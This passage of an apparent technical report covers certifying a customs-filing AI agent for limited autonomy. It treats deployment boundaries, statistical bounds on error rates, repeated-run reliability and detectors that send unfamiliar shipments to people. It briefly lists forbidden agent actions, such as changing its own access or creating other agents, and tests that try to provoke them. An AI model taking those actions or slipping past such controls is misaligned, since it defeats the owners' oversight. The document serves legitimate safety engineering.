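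### Why the claim belongs to one deployment

The claim covers one installation of an agent at one time, with its model version, surrounding software, tools, credentials, environment and a named owner. In an example from Hsu and colleagues, an agent with a read-only login in a test environment poses a different risk from the same product with a login to live systems.

Two brokers who buy the same customs agent may also get different error rates. One has a clean database with the approved code for every product its clients import, and the other has old spreadsheets. The agent can look up the code for the shirts in the first office but has to guess it in the second. The vendor's test results are useful evidence for both brokers, but each still needs to test its own installation. Results from a benchmark such as HSCodeComp are even less relevant to a broker's own installation, because they concern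 a model with the tools the researchers gave it.

The evidence behind a Profile can have one of three levels of assurance. At Level 1, the institution compiles its documents and settings, a named owner signs the result, and nobody runs the agent. At Level 2, the institution tests the agent in its own environment. At Level 3, a qualified independent assessor runs those tests. The four parts of the claim can have different levels, and the lowest is the Profile's overall level. If an outside firm has verified a broker's controls but the broker has only asserted which shipments the agent can handle, the Profile is at Level 1.

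Taking the minimum is sensible, because otherwise strong evidence about passwords could make up for no evidence about T-shirts. However, the levels rank who did the testing, not how much they did. An independent assessor who ran ten cases and one who ran ten thousand could both produce a Level 3 Profile. Hsu and colleagues require minimum results, which they call floors, and a plan that fixes the number of runs, but they list how many runs are enough as an open question.

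### A sample boundary for a customs agent

Hsu and colleagues say that other industries could use the scheme if their own experts wrote the domain. A broker might write the following for the T-shirts. The thresholds are invented.

| Part of the claim | Content |
|---|---|
| Autonomy tier | T3: the agent completes the entry alone and hands over any shipment that fails a condition below |
| Domain | Imports into the United States for existing clients; goods that the invoice describes as knitted T-shirts of 100% cotton; a supplier with at least 12 accepted entries in the past year; the same origin as in those entries; a known invoice layout; no permit; a price per shirt within 10% of the past year's median |
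| Permitted actions | Read documents and past entries (A1), calculate duty (A2), draft (A3), route a shipment to a clerk (A4), add notes to the file (A5), file the entry (A10) |
| Prohibited actions | Everything else, in particular writing to suppliers (A7), paying duty (A9), changing its own access (A11) and creating other agents (A12) |
| Controls | A login that rejects any code outside 6109.10; at most 50 entries a day; a log of every action; a weekly audit sample; a switch that stops all filing |
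| Floors | In testing, no attempt to file outside the domain and no invented fact on an entry |
| Outside the claim | Blended fabrics, new suppliers, new origins, other importing countries, replies to customs officers |
| Validity | One month, or less if the model, the tools or the controls change |

"Established supplier" is now defined by a count of accepted entries, which a program can look up. The domain also describes the goods in the invoice's words and leaves out the HS code, because the agent has to choose that code. If the code were one of the domain's conditions, a wrong choice could qualify a shipment for automatic filing.

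This boundary requires much more trust in the agent than the draft's two examples do. Those are a coding agent that proposes software changes and an agent that investigates alerts about possible financial crime. Both are at T2 and may do nothing above A5. An equally cautious broker would let the agent prepare every T-shirt entry but have a clerk file it.

The broker might want that for drones. But a Profile has one tier per deployment, so an agent that files T-shirt entries but only drafts drone entries needs two Profiles. The simplest solution is probably to run the same model under two logins, one of which cannot file.

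### Why a list of attributes is not tested ground

The sample boundary describes one small class of shipments. Suppose the broker extends it to cover 20 product chapters (the tariff's broad groups of goods), 10 countries of origin, 3 types of document and 4 permit situations. The list fits on one page, but it allows 20 × 10 × 3 × 4 = 2,400 combinations. Some never occur, such as a T-shirt that needs a food permit. If only half occur and the broker wants 100 test cases for each, it still needs 120,000 cases.

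Software testers often reduce the number of cases by covering every pair of values instead of every combination. Each chapter then has to appear with each origin, which takes at least 20 × 10 = 200 cases. The broker can distribute the documents and permits over those 200 cases so that they cover all the other pairs too. But the 200 cases include only one combination in twelve, so they may miss an error that depends on three values, such as one that occurs only on food from one particular country with one particular permit. Covering every set of three values takes at least 20 × 10 × 4 = 800 cases.

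Testing pairs also works best for software that fails every time a bad combination occurs. An agent that gets some pair of values wrong one time in fifty would have a 98% chance of passing the single case that tests that pair.

Most brokers would probably test on past shipments instead, because these are realistic and already have answers. But such a test set misses most of the rare combinations. Suppose half of the 2,400 combinations are rare, each accounting for one entry in 20,000, and the broker picks 5,000 past entries at random. Each rare combination has a 78% chance of not appearing, so about 930 of the 1,200 would go untested. Those 930 make up nearly 5% of the traffic, so an office with 1,000 entries a week would give the agent almost 50 entries a week from untested combinations.

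The random sample is still right for estimating the agent's average error rate over all the traffic. But it can't justify permission for combinations missing from it, and a disaster in any one of them will barely change the average. Hsu and colleagues want each Profile to include a record of the conditions that testers have covered, with the gaps marked. They also ask for cases that are too rare in ordinary traffic, such as conflicting instructions, outdated data, failing tools and attempts to provoke a prohibited action.

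With such a record, the broker can keep the empty combinations outside the perimeter or search older files for examples. It can also invent shipments to fill the gaps, though invented invoices tend to be tidier than real ones.

### Narrow or broad classes

The broker also has to decide how many combinations to put in one case class, which affects what a perimeter's test results mean. ISO lets whoever writes a driving domain choose its level of detail, so a city council that wants to buy a shuttle service may describe its roads more coarsely than the manufacturer does.

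A broad class can hide cases that the agent handles badly. Suppose the broker sets an error limit of 1% and tests the agent on 1,000 shipments of "knitted clothing". The agent makes 2 errors on the 960 shipments of cotton T-shirts and 6 on the 40 shipments of mixed-fiber garments. The overall error rate is 0.8%, so the class passes, although the agent gets 15% of the mixed-fiber shipments wrong. If a new client then brings in enough mixed-fiber garments to make up half the shipments, the error rate rises to about 7.6%, even though the agent hasn't changed.

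Narrow classes avoid this because their members resemble one another, and the broker can see which kind of shipment causes the errors. But each class has fewer test cases. If the broker divides its 1,000 test shipments equally among 50 classes, each gets 20, and 20 correct entries are weak evidence of an error rate below 1%.

Small classes also make it easy to mistake luck for ability. An agent that errs on 5% of every kind of shipment would still get all twenty right in about 18 of the 50 classes. A broker that admitted those 18 classes and rejected the rest would think it had found the agent's strengths, even though the agent's error rate is the same in every class. Narrow classes also waste evidence. An agent reads an invoice for socks much as it reads one for shirts, so a good result on one is some reason to expect a good result on the other.

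How to divide the classes depends more on how the agent could go wrong than on product names. Cotton T-shirts and cotton vests share a heading, and the same facts decide their code, so they can reasonably form one class. The "cotton blend" shirts look almost the same, but their code also depends on fiber weights, so they belong in another class. Hsu and colleagues define the domain of their financial-crime agent this way. It covers alerts about payments that customers split up or pass on quickly, and excludes sanctions evasion and laundering through trade, although a bank might call all of these "alert triage".

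The broker should fix its classes before it sees the results, and test extra cases from any part of a class it suspects is weak. If that part does worse, the broker can split it off and gather new evidence for the rest of the class.

### How a new case can match every attribute

Suppose the usual supplier sends 2,000 knitted cotton T-shirts for six-month-old babies. The origin, invoice layout and fiber are the same as always, no permit is needed, and the price is close to the usual one. The shipment meets every condition in the sample boundary. But the tariff puts knitted clothes for babies under heading 61.11, so code 6109.10 is wrong. The broker's list doesn't mention size because all the earlier shirts were for adults.

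Driving has the same problem. In one of SAE International's examples, a driverless car meets unannounced roadworks inside its operational design domain. It cannot find a way around them, so a person at a remote site has to give it a new path.

A shipment can also match the list because a recorded value is wrong. The system Bensalem and colleagues describe checks an estimate of the world's state. A customs program similarly checks the information in the documents, so an invoice with an outdated origin would pass.

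The broker can add "adult sizes only" once somebody has noticed the baby clothes. But each new two-valued attribute doubles the number of possible combinations, from 2,400 to 4,800 in the broker's larger scheme, and spreads the same test cases more thinly. A longer list therefore can't close every gap, so the broker also needs a run-time check that can flag an unusual shipment even when nobody has listed the attribute that makes it unusual.

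## How many successes make a kind of case proven?

Once the broker has written down the T-shirt class, it can start counting the agent's successes. Suppose it wants to know that the agent gets fewer than 1% of these entries wrong, and the agent makes no mistakes on 100 past shipments. That is encouraging, but an agent that errs on exactly 1% of entries would do the same about 37% of the time. The broker needs more cases, and it can calculate how many with basic probability.

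### The rule of three

If the agent gets each entry wrong with probability p, and the entries are independent of one another, the chance of n correct entries in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The broker wants the n at which an agent right at the limit has only a 5% chance of a perfect score:

**(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p**

The 3 appears because ln 0.05 is almost exactly −3 and ln(1 − p) is very close to −p when p is small. After n flawless cases, we can therefore be 95% confident that the error rate is below about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. The exact number of flawless cases needed is 299 for a limit of 1% and 2,995 for a limit of 0.1%. An office with 200 such shipments a week would need about a week and a half to collect 299 cases and about 15 weeks to collect 2,995.

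The 95% means that an agent with a true error rate of 1% or more would pass such a test at most one time in twenty. It doesn't mean that a passing agent has a 95% chance of being below the 1% limit, because that chance also depends on how likely the agent was to be that good before the test.

If the agent makes one mistake, the broker can still reach the same conclusion with more cases. It adds the chance of exactly one mistake, n × p × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹, to the chance of none, and finds the n at which the sum falls to 5%. For a 1% limit, n is 473.

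| Error limit | Cases needed with no errors | Cases needed with one error |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 46 |
| 5% | 59 | 93 |
| 2% | 149 | 236 |
| 1% | 299 | 473 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | about 4,740 |

A test that allows no errors often rejects good agents. An agent that errs on 0.2% of entries, a fifth of the 1% limit, has only a 55% chance of getting 299 in a row right. If the broker plans for 473 entries and allows one error, the same agent passes 76% of the time. But the broker has to choose its plan before it starts. If it begins with 299 entries, sees one error and then continues to 473, it will admit an agent with a 1% error rate about 7.6% of the time instead of 5%.

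### When 299 cases are worth fewer

The formula assumes that each test case is an independent random draw from the shipments the agent will later handle. Real test sets rarely meet this assumption, and most of the ways they violate it make the agent look better than it is.

Suppose 300 flawless entries come from ten suppliers, 30 from each, and the agent's success depends entirely on whether it can read a supplier's invoice layout. The broker has then effectively run only ten trials, and ten successes out of ten are compatible with an agent that fails on as many as 26% of suppliers. This matters because the sample boundary in the previous section admits any supplier after 12 accepted entries, so new layouts will keep arriving. If the class contained only the original ten suppliers, the failure rate on other suppliers would be irrelevant, since the broker would have tested them all.

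Running the agent several times on each shipment creates the same problem. Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, give a formula for the uncertainty of an average success rate over M tasks with N runs of each:

**variance = v/M + q/(N × M)**

Here v is how much the tasks differ in difficulty, and q is the average variation between runs of the same task. More runs per task shrink only the q term. In a simulated example with 20 tasks and 20 runs of each, the standard error (the typical size of the sampling error) was 7.3 percentage points. Counting the 400 runs as 400 separate cases would have given 2.5 points.

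v can be much larger than q. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) reports that for an agent built on Anthropic's Sonnet model, 78% of the variance lay between tasks. At that share, five runs of one shipment give about as much information as 1.2 runs of different shipments.

A sample chosen for convenience can also mislead. The easiest shipments to collect are recent ones with complete electronic files and no queries from customs. If a fifth of real shipments come with poorly scanned documents, and the agent gets 10% of those wrong, its overall error rate is at least 2%, but a test set without such shipments could easily show no errors. Adding more cases from the same archive would make the broker more confident in the wrong error rate without correcting it.

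Errors in the test itself can also make a reliable agent fail. Another expert disagreed with 2% of the HSCodeComp answer key. If a broker's reference codes are wrong at that rate, a perfect agent will appear to make about six mistakes in 299 entries and will have roughly one chance in 400 of passing. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) discarded 24 of the 50 tasks in a popular test of airline customer-service agents because other researchers had found wrong answers or ambiguous instructions in them. The agents' accuracy rose significantly on the other 26.

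Wrong reference answers can also make an agent look more accurate than it is. If a clerk misclassified a product two years ago and the agent copies the old code, the test records a success. A broker that rechecks only the cases where the agent and the reference answer disagree will correct only the errors that lower the agent's score, so it should also have an expert recheck some of the cases where they agree.

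Finally, the broker may use the same cases to improve the agent and then to judge it. Suppose the agent makes four errors in 299 entries, and the staff rewrite its instructions until it gets all four right. The next run has no errors, but those four were only a sample of the ways the agent goes wrong. Trying more versions also makes it more likely that one will get a perfect score by luck. If the staff try 20 versions that each err on 1% of entries, and the versions fail independently, there is a 64% chance that at least one gets all 299 right.

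A repair can also break something else. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, argue that the only apparent way to be confident a fix has added no new fault is to run the software for a long time afterwards without a failure. Agents warrant the same caution. Milletarì and Kundu compared a Qwen model before and after further training on tasks from *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026), a benchmark modeled on confidential business cases. In banking support, the average success rate rose from 48% to 62%, yet the trained model did worse on 28 of the 104 tasks. Some of those declines are probably noise, but a broker that changes its agent should restart the count from zero, with shipments that nobody used while making the change.

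All of this also assumes that the agent behaves in a test as it does at work.

### The same case, run again

A conventional program gives the same answer every time it receives the same invoice, but an agent built on a language model may not. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) tested three coding models on 500 software repairs, using two agent programs and two settings of "temperature", which controls how randomly a model picks its words. They repeated each combination ten times, for a total of 60,000 attempts. The same agent's score varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points across the ten repetitions. Scores varied even at temperature zero, where the model should in theory be deterministic, because the computers that run it round and group their calculations slightly differently each time.

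The rule of three still holds despite this randomness if the broker runs each of 299 different shipments once. Each trial includes the randomness, so the bound covers the error rate averaged over both shipments and runs. The randomness matters when the broker assumes that a shipment the agent handled correctly once will go right again, or reruns a failed shipment until it passes.

Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024), in *τ-bench*, introduced a measure of repeatability called pass^k: the chance that an agent succeeds in all k independent runs of the same task, averaged over the tasks. If the agent succeeded in c of n runs, the estimate for one task is

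**pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)**

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs from n. Suppose the agent files one T-shirt entry correctly in 8 runs out of 10. Its success rate is 80%. There are 120 ways to choose three of the ten runs, and 56 of them contain only successes, so pass^3 is 47%. The similarly named pass@k is the chance that at least one of k runs succeeds. For pass@3, the result here is 100%, because any three runs include a success. That is useful to a programmer who can try three solutions and keep the one that works, but a broker files an entry once.

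Two agents with the same average can have very different values of pass^k. An agent that gets the same 80% of shipments right every time and the other 20% wrong has a pass^3 of 80%. An agent with an 80% chance of getting each shipment right has a pass^3 of 51%. A broker may be able to describe and exclude the shipments that the first agent gets wrong, but excluding shipments doesn't make the second agent more reliable, because it is equally likely to fail on any of them.

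Yao and colleagues tested agents with simulated customers of a shop and an airline. GPT-4o completed about 61% of 115 retail tasks in one run, but its pass^8 was about 25%. More recent agents' scores also drop when every repeated run must succeed. *BizAgentBench* (2026) covers business tasks and counts a run as a success only if the agent reaches the goal, follows the required process and leaves protected data and settings alone. The last column of this table gives the pass^k each agent would have if it had the same chance of success on every task.

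| Test | Agent | One run | All k runs | All k runs if every task were equally hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yao and colleagues, 115 retail tasks | GPT-4o | 61% | 25% (k = 8) | 1.9% |
| Bjarnason and colleagues, 500 coding tasks | DeepSWE-preview | 34.4% | 15.5% (k = 5) | 0.5% |
| Bjarnason and colleagues | Devstral-2 | 63.5% | 49.1% (k = 5) | 10.3% |
| *BizAgentBench*, 50 business tasks | GPT-6 Sol | 61.3% | 40.0% (k = 3) | 23.0% |
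| *BizAgentBench* | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 43.3% | 26.0% (k = 3) | 8.1% |
| *BizAgentBench* | GLM-5.3-Flash | 43.3% | 22.0% (k = 3) | 8.1% |

Success rates drop from one run to several, but every agent still does far better than the last column, so its failures cluster on particular tasks. A perimeter depends on this clustering, which is only partial. In *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation*, an agent passed 24 tasks at least once but only 12 of them every time. One successful run is therefore not enough to tell which tasks an agent passes reliably.

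Rabanser and colleagues ran 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, five times on each task in two benchmarks. They scored consistency as (2s − 1)², where s is the share of successful runs. The score is 1 if an agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. Consistency remained low for all the models, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. The researchers suspect that larger models vary more between runs because they have more ways to approach a task.

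An agent can be consistently wrong. *DMAIC-Bench* (2026) includes tasks in which the agent should divert the work instead of proceeding or stopping. Eleven of 13 agents failed each of these tasks at least once in three attempts, and the failures recurred across attempts. Rerunning such an agent and checking whether its answers differ would miss many of its mistakes.

The agents in these tests fail on a third or more of their tasks, so the results are weak evidence about T-shirts. If an agent's average error rate on a class is 1%, its pass^5 must be at least 95%, because five runs with a 1% chance of failure each have at most a 5% chance of including a failure. Once a class is that reliable, the broker needs repeated runs mainly to find the remaining errors. Hsu and colleagues suggest additional runs where results vary or mistakes are more serious. If one shipment in the test set gets three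 different codes in five runs, a person should look at what is unusual about it.

### Testing fifty classes at once

One time in twenty, a test with 95% confidence admits a class whose true error rate is exactly at the limit. That may be an acceptable risk with one class. But if the broker tests 50 classes, and the agent's true error rate is exactly 1% on each, the broker will wrongly admit two or three of them on average, and has about a 92% chance of admitting at least one.

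The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the permitted 5% by the number of tests. Each class then has to pass at 99.9% confidence:

**n = ln 0.001 / ln 0.99 ≈ 688**

The chance of wrongly admitting even one of the 50 classes is now at most 5%. Each class needs 688 flawless cases instead of 299, which raises the maximum total from 14,950 to 34,400. The actual total will usually be smaller, because a class can drop out at its first error. Good classes are also more likely to fail the test. An agent that errs on 0.1% of a class's entries has a 74% chance of getting 299 right in a row, but only a 50% chance of getting 688.

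For T-shirts and similar goods, the full correction is probably excessive. Classes that wrongly pass a test of 299 cases are usually only a little over the limit, since a class with a 2% error rate passes about once in 400 tests. A broker might accept two or three of its 50 classes being slightly over the limit, but it shouldn't where mistakes are expensive. Either way, it should report how many classes it tested, because twelve passes are much weaker evidence if it tested 200 classes than if it tested 15.

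Picking the top vendor from a league table involves a similar selection. *CRM-Agent-Bench* (2026) compared 16 systems on 555 tasks. The top two were only five tasks apart in the first round, so the benchmark was run twice more to check whether the order held. A broker who chose between those two systems on the first round alone could easily be choosing the luckier one.

### Why testing cannot prove very low error rates

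The rule of three requires a very large number of test cases when an error must be extremely rare. The broker would need about three million test cases without an error to show that its agent will release an unlicensed chemical at most once in a million entries. At 200 cases a week, that would take almost 290 years.

Engineers met this problem long before there were AI agents. A common requirement for critical systems in civil aircraft is fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. Littlewood and Strigini asked what somebody with no prior knowledge of a program should conclude after watching it run for t₀ hours without a failure. With a particular mathematical description of ignorance, the chance that it runs for another t hours without failing is

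**R(t) = t₀ / (t₀ + t)**

A program that has run for a thousand hours without failure has even odds of getting through the next thousand. To get even odds on a billion hours, someone would have to watch it run without failure for a billion hours, or about 114,000 years. These odds depend on how one represents prior ignorance about the program, but no reasonable choice closes a gap of several orders of magnitude between the hours observed and the hours required.

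Finding and fixing faults has diminishing returns too. Faults that show up often get fixed early, so those that remain rarely show up, and fixing each one helps less. Littlewood and Strigini give data from a military-style command and control system. After 40 failures, total testing time was 22 times the average time between failures. After 130 failures, that average had risen almost fourfold, but total testing time was 70 times the new average. In some other large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of operation.

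*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock for the research organization RAND, applied the rule-of-three calculation to driverless cars. American drivers had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that driverless cars were no worse, a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars running day and night at 25 miles an hour would need about 12.5 years to do that. Measuring the death rate to within 20%, instead of just showing that it is below a limit, would require observing about 96 deaths over 8.8 billion miles, which would take the same fleet 400 years.

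A thousand cars could drive the 275 million miles in 15 months, but the developer would have to leave the software essentially unchanged all that time for the miles to count as one test. Kalra and Paddock also point out that safer cars are harder to assess because they produce fewer failures to count.

### Using other evidence

An agent's record on similar cases could reduce the number of successes it needs on a new kind. If it has already handled 299 entries for cotton vests correctly, the broker has some reason to trust it with cotton T-shirts, because the same facts decide the code. The broker might count each vest entry as a third of a T-shirt entry and require about 200 correct T-shirt entries instead of 299. But the data don't supply that fraction, so the broker has to judge how similar the two kinds are, and Littlewood and Strigini found no convincing measure of similarity for software.

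A short record of success proves little, even if it is perfect. If a development method has produced n successful systems in n attempts, and nothing else is known about it, the expected chance that the next system succeeds is (n + 1)/(n + 2). Ten successes in ten attempts give 92%. Combining such a record with a long test helps only modestly. A short test can leave someone confident in a failure rate of one in a billion hours only if they nearly believed it beforehand. A broker with a failure limit of 1% is in a much better position, because it may need only a few hundred more cases to reach its goal, rather than a billion hours of testing.

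Simulation can supply the missing volume. The broker could generate 3,000 invoices with different fiber contents, misspellings and page layouts, and have the agent process them overnight. This is a good way to find faults. Rabanser and colleagues recommend tests that rename data fields, reorder responses and make tools fail on purpose. They found that many agents handle technical faults well but go wrong when someone rewords an instruction. Still, 3,000 flawless simulated entries put a bound on the error rate only for simulated invoices. If the program that generates the invoices never includes a baby's T-shirt, the test won't reveal that the agent codes baby clothes as adult clothes. Littlewood and Strigini raise much the same objection to mathematical proofs of software, because a proof applies to a formal description of the system and its surroundings, and the real surroundings may differ.

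The most useful reply for customs is to limit the harm an error can do. Bishop (2016), in *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take*, suggested that testers of driverless cars count crashes instead of deaths, since seat belts and air bags would still keep many crashes from becoming fatal. By his reading of the RAND graph, about a million miles would then be enough, or one year for 100 cars driving 10,000 miles each. Thomas (2016), under the same title, replied that this holds only if the cars meet the same conditions as human drivers, and equally often. Bishop's method also works only if driverless cars' crashes are no deadlier than those of human drivers.

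In the customs office, the daily limit and the restricted login from the sample boundary do the job of seat belts, and the broker could add a cap on the value of each entry. These are small, conventional programs that somebody can check far more thoroughly than a language model. Rabanser and colleagues likewise separate the frequency of violations from their severity:

**risk = chance of a violation × expected severity if one occurs**

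Suppose a wrong T-shirt entry costs $40 to correct and 1% of entries are wrong. These errors cost an average of $0.40 per entry. A mistake that happens once in 100,000 entries but costs $500,000 averages $5 per entry, more than twelve times as much, and would almost certainly not appear in 299 test cases. These figures are invented, but they show why the broker should use its test cases to check for frequent, cheap errors and use hard limits to block rare, expensive ones.

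### Cases that never reach 299

A broker that clears ten crop-spraying drones a year would need 30 years to collect 299 entries, and the tariff would change long before then. Three years of flawless entries, 30 in all, would show only that the error rate is below about 10%. If people get 2% wrong, as in the earlier example, the broker has no evidence that the agent is as accurate as they are.

For a rare class where mistakes do little harm and are easy to correct, an error limit of 5% (59 flawless cases) or 10% (29 flawless cases) may be acceptable. The broker can also merge several rare classes if the same facts decide their codes, but not just to reach 299 cases, since a broad class can hide a type of case that the agent handles badly. Test cases shared by other brokers would help find faults but can't replace tests of the broker's own installation.

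It is often better to split the work on each entry between a clerk and the agent than to assign whole kinds of goods to one or the other. A drone entry is unusual because of its code and perhaps its radio approval, but the invoice, value and filing may be handled the same way as for hundreds of other products. The broker can define a class of entries for which a clerk has already supplied the code and checked the permits, and the agent does the rest. That class could reach 299 cases within days. The broker would still have to test the agent's steps together, on entries from many kinds of goods, and leave any drone entry with an unfamiliar document or an unclear value to the clerk.

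## How can a system tell that a case is unfamiliar?

The broker's software has to recognize unfamiliar cases before it can leave them to a clerk, usually when no person has seen the shipment yet. It can apply fixed rules, measure how much a shipment differs from tested ones, compare the agent's answers when the same question is repeated, or ask the agent to assess whether it has enough knowledge to handle the case.

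Suppose a supplier of garden sprayers has used the same broker for years, and the agent has permission to file the supplier's entries alone. The products range from $20 hand pumps to $9,000 tractor-mounted machines. This month the supplier sends its first crop-spraying drones, at $8,000 each. The invoice has the usual layout and describes each one as a "battery-powered agricultural sprayer, 10-liter tank", without using the word "drone".

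### Fixed rules on attributes

A short program can read the fields of each entry and stop the shipment if any value is not on the list of tested values. If the broker has tested the agent only on sprayers made in Italy and China, a shipment from Vietnam goes to a person. A shipment that needs a permit also goes to a person if none of the tested shipments needed one.

The drones come from the same country as the other sprayers, and their price is within the tested range. They contain a radio that may need an approval, but the supplier didn't mention it. The permit field is empty, so the rules let the shipment through.

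Fixed rules are the obvious place to start, because anyone can read them and the same entry always gets the same result. But they catch only differences in fields that somebody thought to list and the supplier filled in correctly. A rule that sends every new product number to a person would catch the drones, but also every new hose and nozzle, and most of what a fashion supplier ships at the start of a season.

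A rule that escalates any shipment for which the agent picks an untested code can miss unfamiliar goods. Some classifiers can choose only among the codes in their training data. *An Ensemble-based approach for assigning text to correct Harmonized system code* (2022) gives the example of code 7601.20, for aluminum alloys, which a model cannot assign if its training classes don't include it. Such a classifier would give the drones one of the codes it was trained on, so the rule would not escalate the shipment. An agent built on a language model can produce any code, but if it mistakes the drones for ordinary sprayers, it will choose a tested one.

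### Distance from tested cases

A language model converts text into long lists of numbers before it produces an answer. Similar texts generally get similar lists, so the broker can treat each list as a point and measure how far a new shipment's point is from those of the tested shipments.

*Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors* (2022) describes a simple version, developed for images. To use it for customs, the broker runs its tested entries through the model, which turns each into a list of numbers (a vector). It scales the vectors to the same length and stores them. It then converts and scales the new shipment in the same way and measures the distance to the k-th nearest stored entry. If k is 5 and the fifth-nearest entry is 0.6 away, the shipment's score is 0.6. The shipment goes to a person if its score exceeds a threshold. Using the fifth neighbor instead of the first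 helps when the stored entries contain a mistake. If one drone had been stored among the sprayers by mistake, the next drone would be very close to that entry, but its fifth-nearest neighbor would still be farther away.

Mahalanobis distance is a common alternative. It measures the distance to the center of the nearest known class and adjusts for how much familiar cases vary. *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (2025) gives a definition that amounts to

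**d² = the smallest value, over all classes, of (h − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ)**

where h is the new shipment's list of numbers, μ is the center of a class, and Σ describes how familiar cases spread around their centers. Suppose sprayers vary a lot in one direction, with a standard deviation of 2, and very little in another, with a standard deviation of 0.1. A shipment one unit from the center in the first direction is half a standard deviation away, which is ordinary. One unit in the second direction is ten standard deviations, which is extremely unusual.

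Either method might catch the drones if the packing list mentions propellers. But if the documents mention only tanks and spraying, as usual, the shipment may look familiar. The choice of model also matters. Müller and Hein (2025) found in *Mahalanobis++* that the success of Mahalanobis detection varied widely among image models. Scaling the vectors that represent the images to equal length improved detection consistently across the 44 models they tested.

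Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that distance methods have a more basic problem. These methods measure whether the model represents a case unusually, but the operator wants to know whether the case is of a new kind. A model may never have learned the features that distinguish new kinds from familiar ones. They trained an image classifier on airplanes, cats and trucks, then used Mahalanobis distance to detect dogs. A random dog scored as more unusual than a random familiar picture 53.7% of the time, barely better than the 50% expected by chance. The model had learned features that separate cats from airplanes and trucks, and dogs and cats look similar on those features.

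Even if the model has learned the right features, irrelevant ones can obscure them. In larger image models, Li and colleagues improved detection of unfamiliar images by more than ten percentage points on average by keeping only the most useful features. But they needed examples of the unfamiliar images to find those features, and the best selection for one kind of unfamiliar image made detection of other kinds worse. A customs broker would have the same difficulty because it doesn't know in advance whether it will need features that help spot drones, such as rotors and radios, or features that help spot baby clothes, such as garment sizes.

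A large language model has been trained on text about both drones and sprayers, so it probably represents them differently when the documents make the difference clear. That should make it better at recognizing unfamiliar cases than the classifier that was never trained on dogs. But Li and colleagues argue that larger models and more data don't remove the basic mismatch. If the documents share a supplier, layout and vocabulary, those similarities could easily outweigh one mention of a propeller.

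### A threshold from 999 familiar cases

A distance of 0.6 is hard to interpret by itself. *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* (Bates, Candès and colleagues, 2021) shows how to turn any such score into a test with a known rate of false alarms, using a family of statistical methods called conformal inference.

The broker sets aside 999 familiar entries that it didn't use to build the detector, and scores each of them. When a new shipment arrives, it computes

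**p = (1 + number of the 999 entries that score at least as unusual) / 1,000**

and escalates the shipment if p is 0.01 or less. If four of the 999 entries have a distance of 0.6 or more, p is 0.005 for the drones, and they go to a person. If 39 do, p is 0.04 and the agent keeps them.

The threshold works because a familiar shipment is a random draw from the same population as the 999. It is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the combined ranking, so it ranks among the ten most unusual 1% of the time. This holds whatever the score measures, as long as ties are rare.

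But the test doesn't limit how many unfamiliar cases it misses. Suppose the broker replaces the distance with a random number. The test will still send 1% of familiar shipments to people, but it will also catch only 1% of unfamiliar ones. It will catch a larger share of drones only if they score higher than sprayers, and the broker can't check this with the 999 entries because they contain no drones.

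The 1% is also an average over all the sets of 999 entries that the broker might have drawn. The long-run rate of false escalations varies from set to set, following a Beta(10, 990) distribution. In nine sets out of ten, it lies between about 0.5% and 1.6%. With 9,999 entries, the range narrows to about 0.8% to 1.2%.

Bates and colleagues offer a stricter test for users who want a guarantee about their own set of entries. With 1,000 entries and 90% confidence, it raises a p-value of 0.025 to about 0.038, so it flags fewer cases. A customs broker probably has little use for it, because at the rates in the earlier error calculation, a missed unfamiliar case adds about 19 times as many expected errors as a false escalation.

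The guarantee also fails if familiar shipments change. If a big supplier redesigns its invoice, ordinary entries may rank among the most unusual 1%, and the broker will have to collect a new set.

### Disagreement between answers

Another approach is to have the agent classify the drones five times, or to give the invoice to several models, and escalate if the answers differ. If four runs choose a sprayer code and one chooses an aircraft code, a clerk should look at the shipment. The method doesn't need access to a model's internal numbers, so it works with models that a broker can reach only through a vendor.

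Comparing repeated runs works only if the agent is unsure. If each run has an 80% chance of choosing the sprayer code and a 20% chance of choosing the aircraft code, all five runs agree about a third of the time. If the chance of the sprayer code is 95%, they agree 77% of the time. If nothing in the documents suggests an aircraft, the agent may choose the sprayer code every time. The earlier experiments on repeated runs found many mistakes that recurred from run to run. Using different models helps only if they don't all miss the same things, and they all have to read the same incomplete invoice.

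Disagreement is also common on familiar cases. The runs could split evenly on the "cotton blend" T-shirts, which are ambiguous but familiar. Li and colleagues make the same objection to uncertainty methods in general, since a model can be unsure about a familiar case and confident about a new one. A classifier for cats and dogs may confidently label an airplane as one or the other. They found that combining several models doesn't solve this problem.

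### Asking the agent whether it knows enough

The broker can also instruct the agent to stop if it lacks the knowledge or information to file an entry. This is attractive because the agent can use everything it has read. It might notice that a sprayer with a 10-liter tank and a flight battery is probably a drone, even though nobody wrote a rule about flight batteries.

However, the agent doesn't know which kinds of shipments the broker has tested it on unless somebody tells it. It may know a lot about drones, truthfully answer that it can classify one, and file a kind of entry it has not been tested on. The instruction should therefore describe the proven classes and ask whether the shipment belongs to one of them.

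Most experiments test the narrower question of whether a model can detect that a question has no answer or that a task lacks necessary information. In *AbstentionBench*, Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) tested 20 models on 20 datasets with more than 35,000 unanswerable questions. One asks how much medicine to give a dog at 5 mg per kilogram but omits the dog's weight. Others contain false assumptions or have answers that changed after the model's training. A model passed if it expressed uncertainty, asked for clarification or otherwise declined to give a definite answer.

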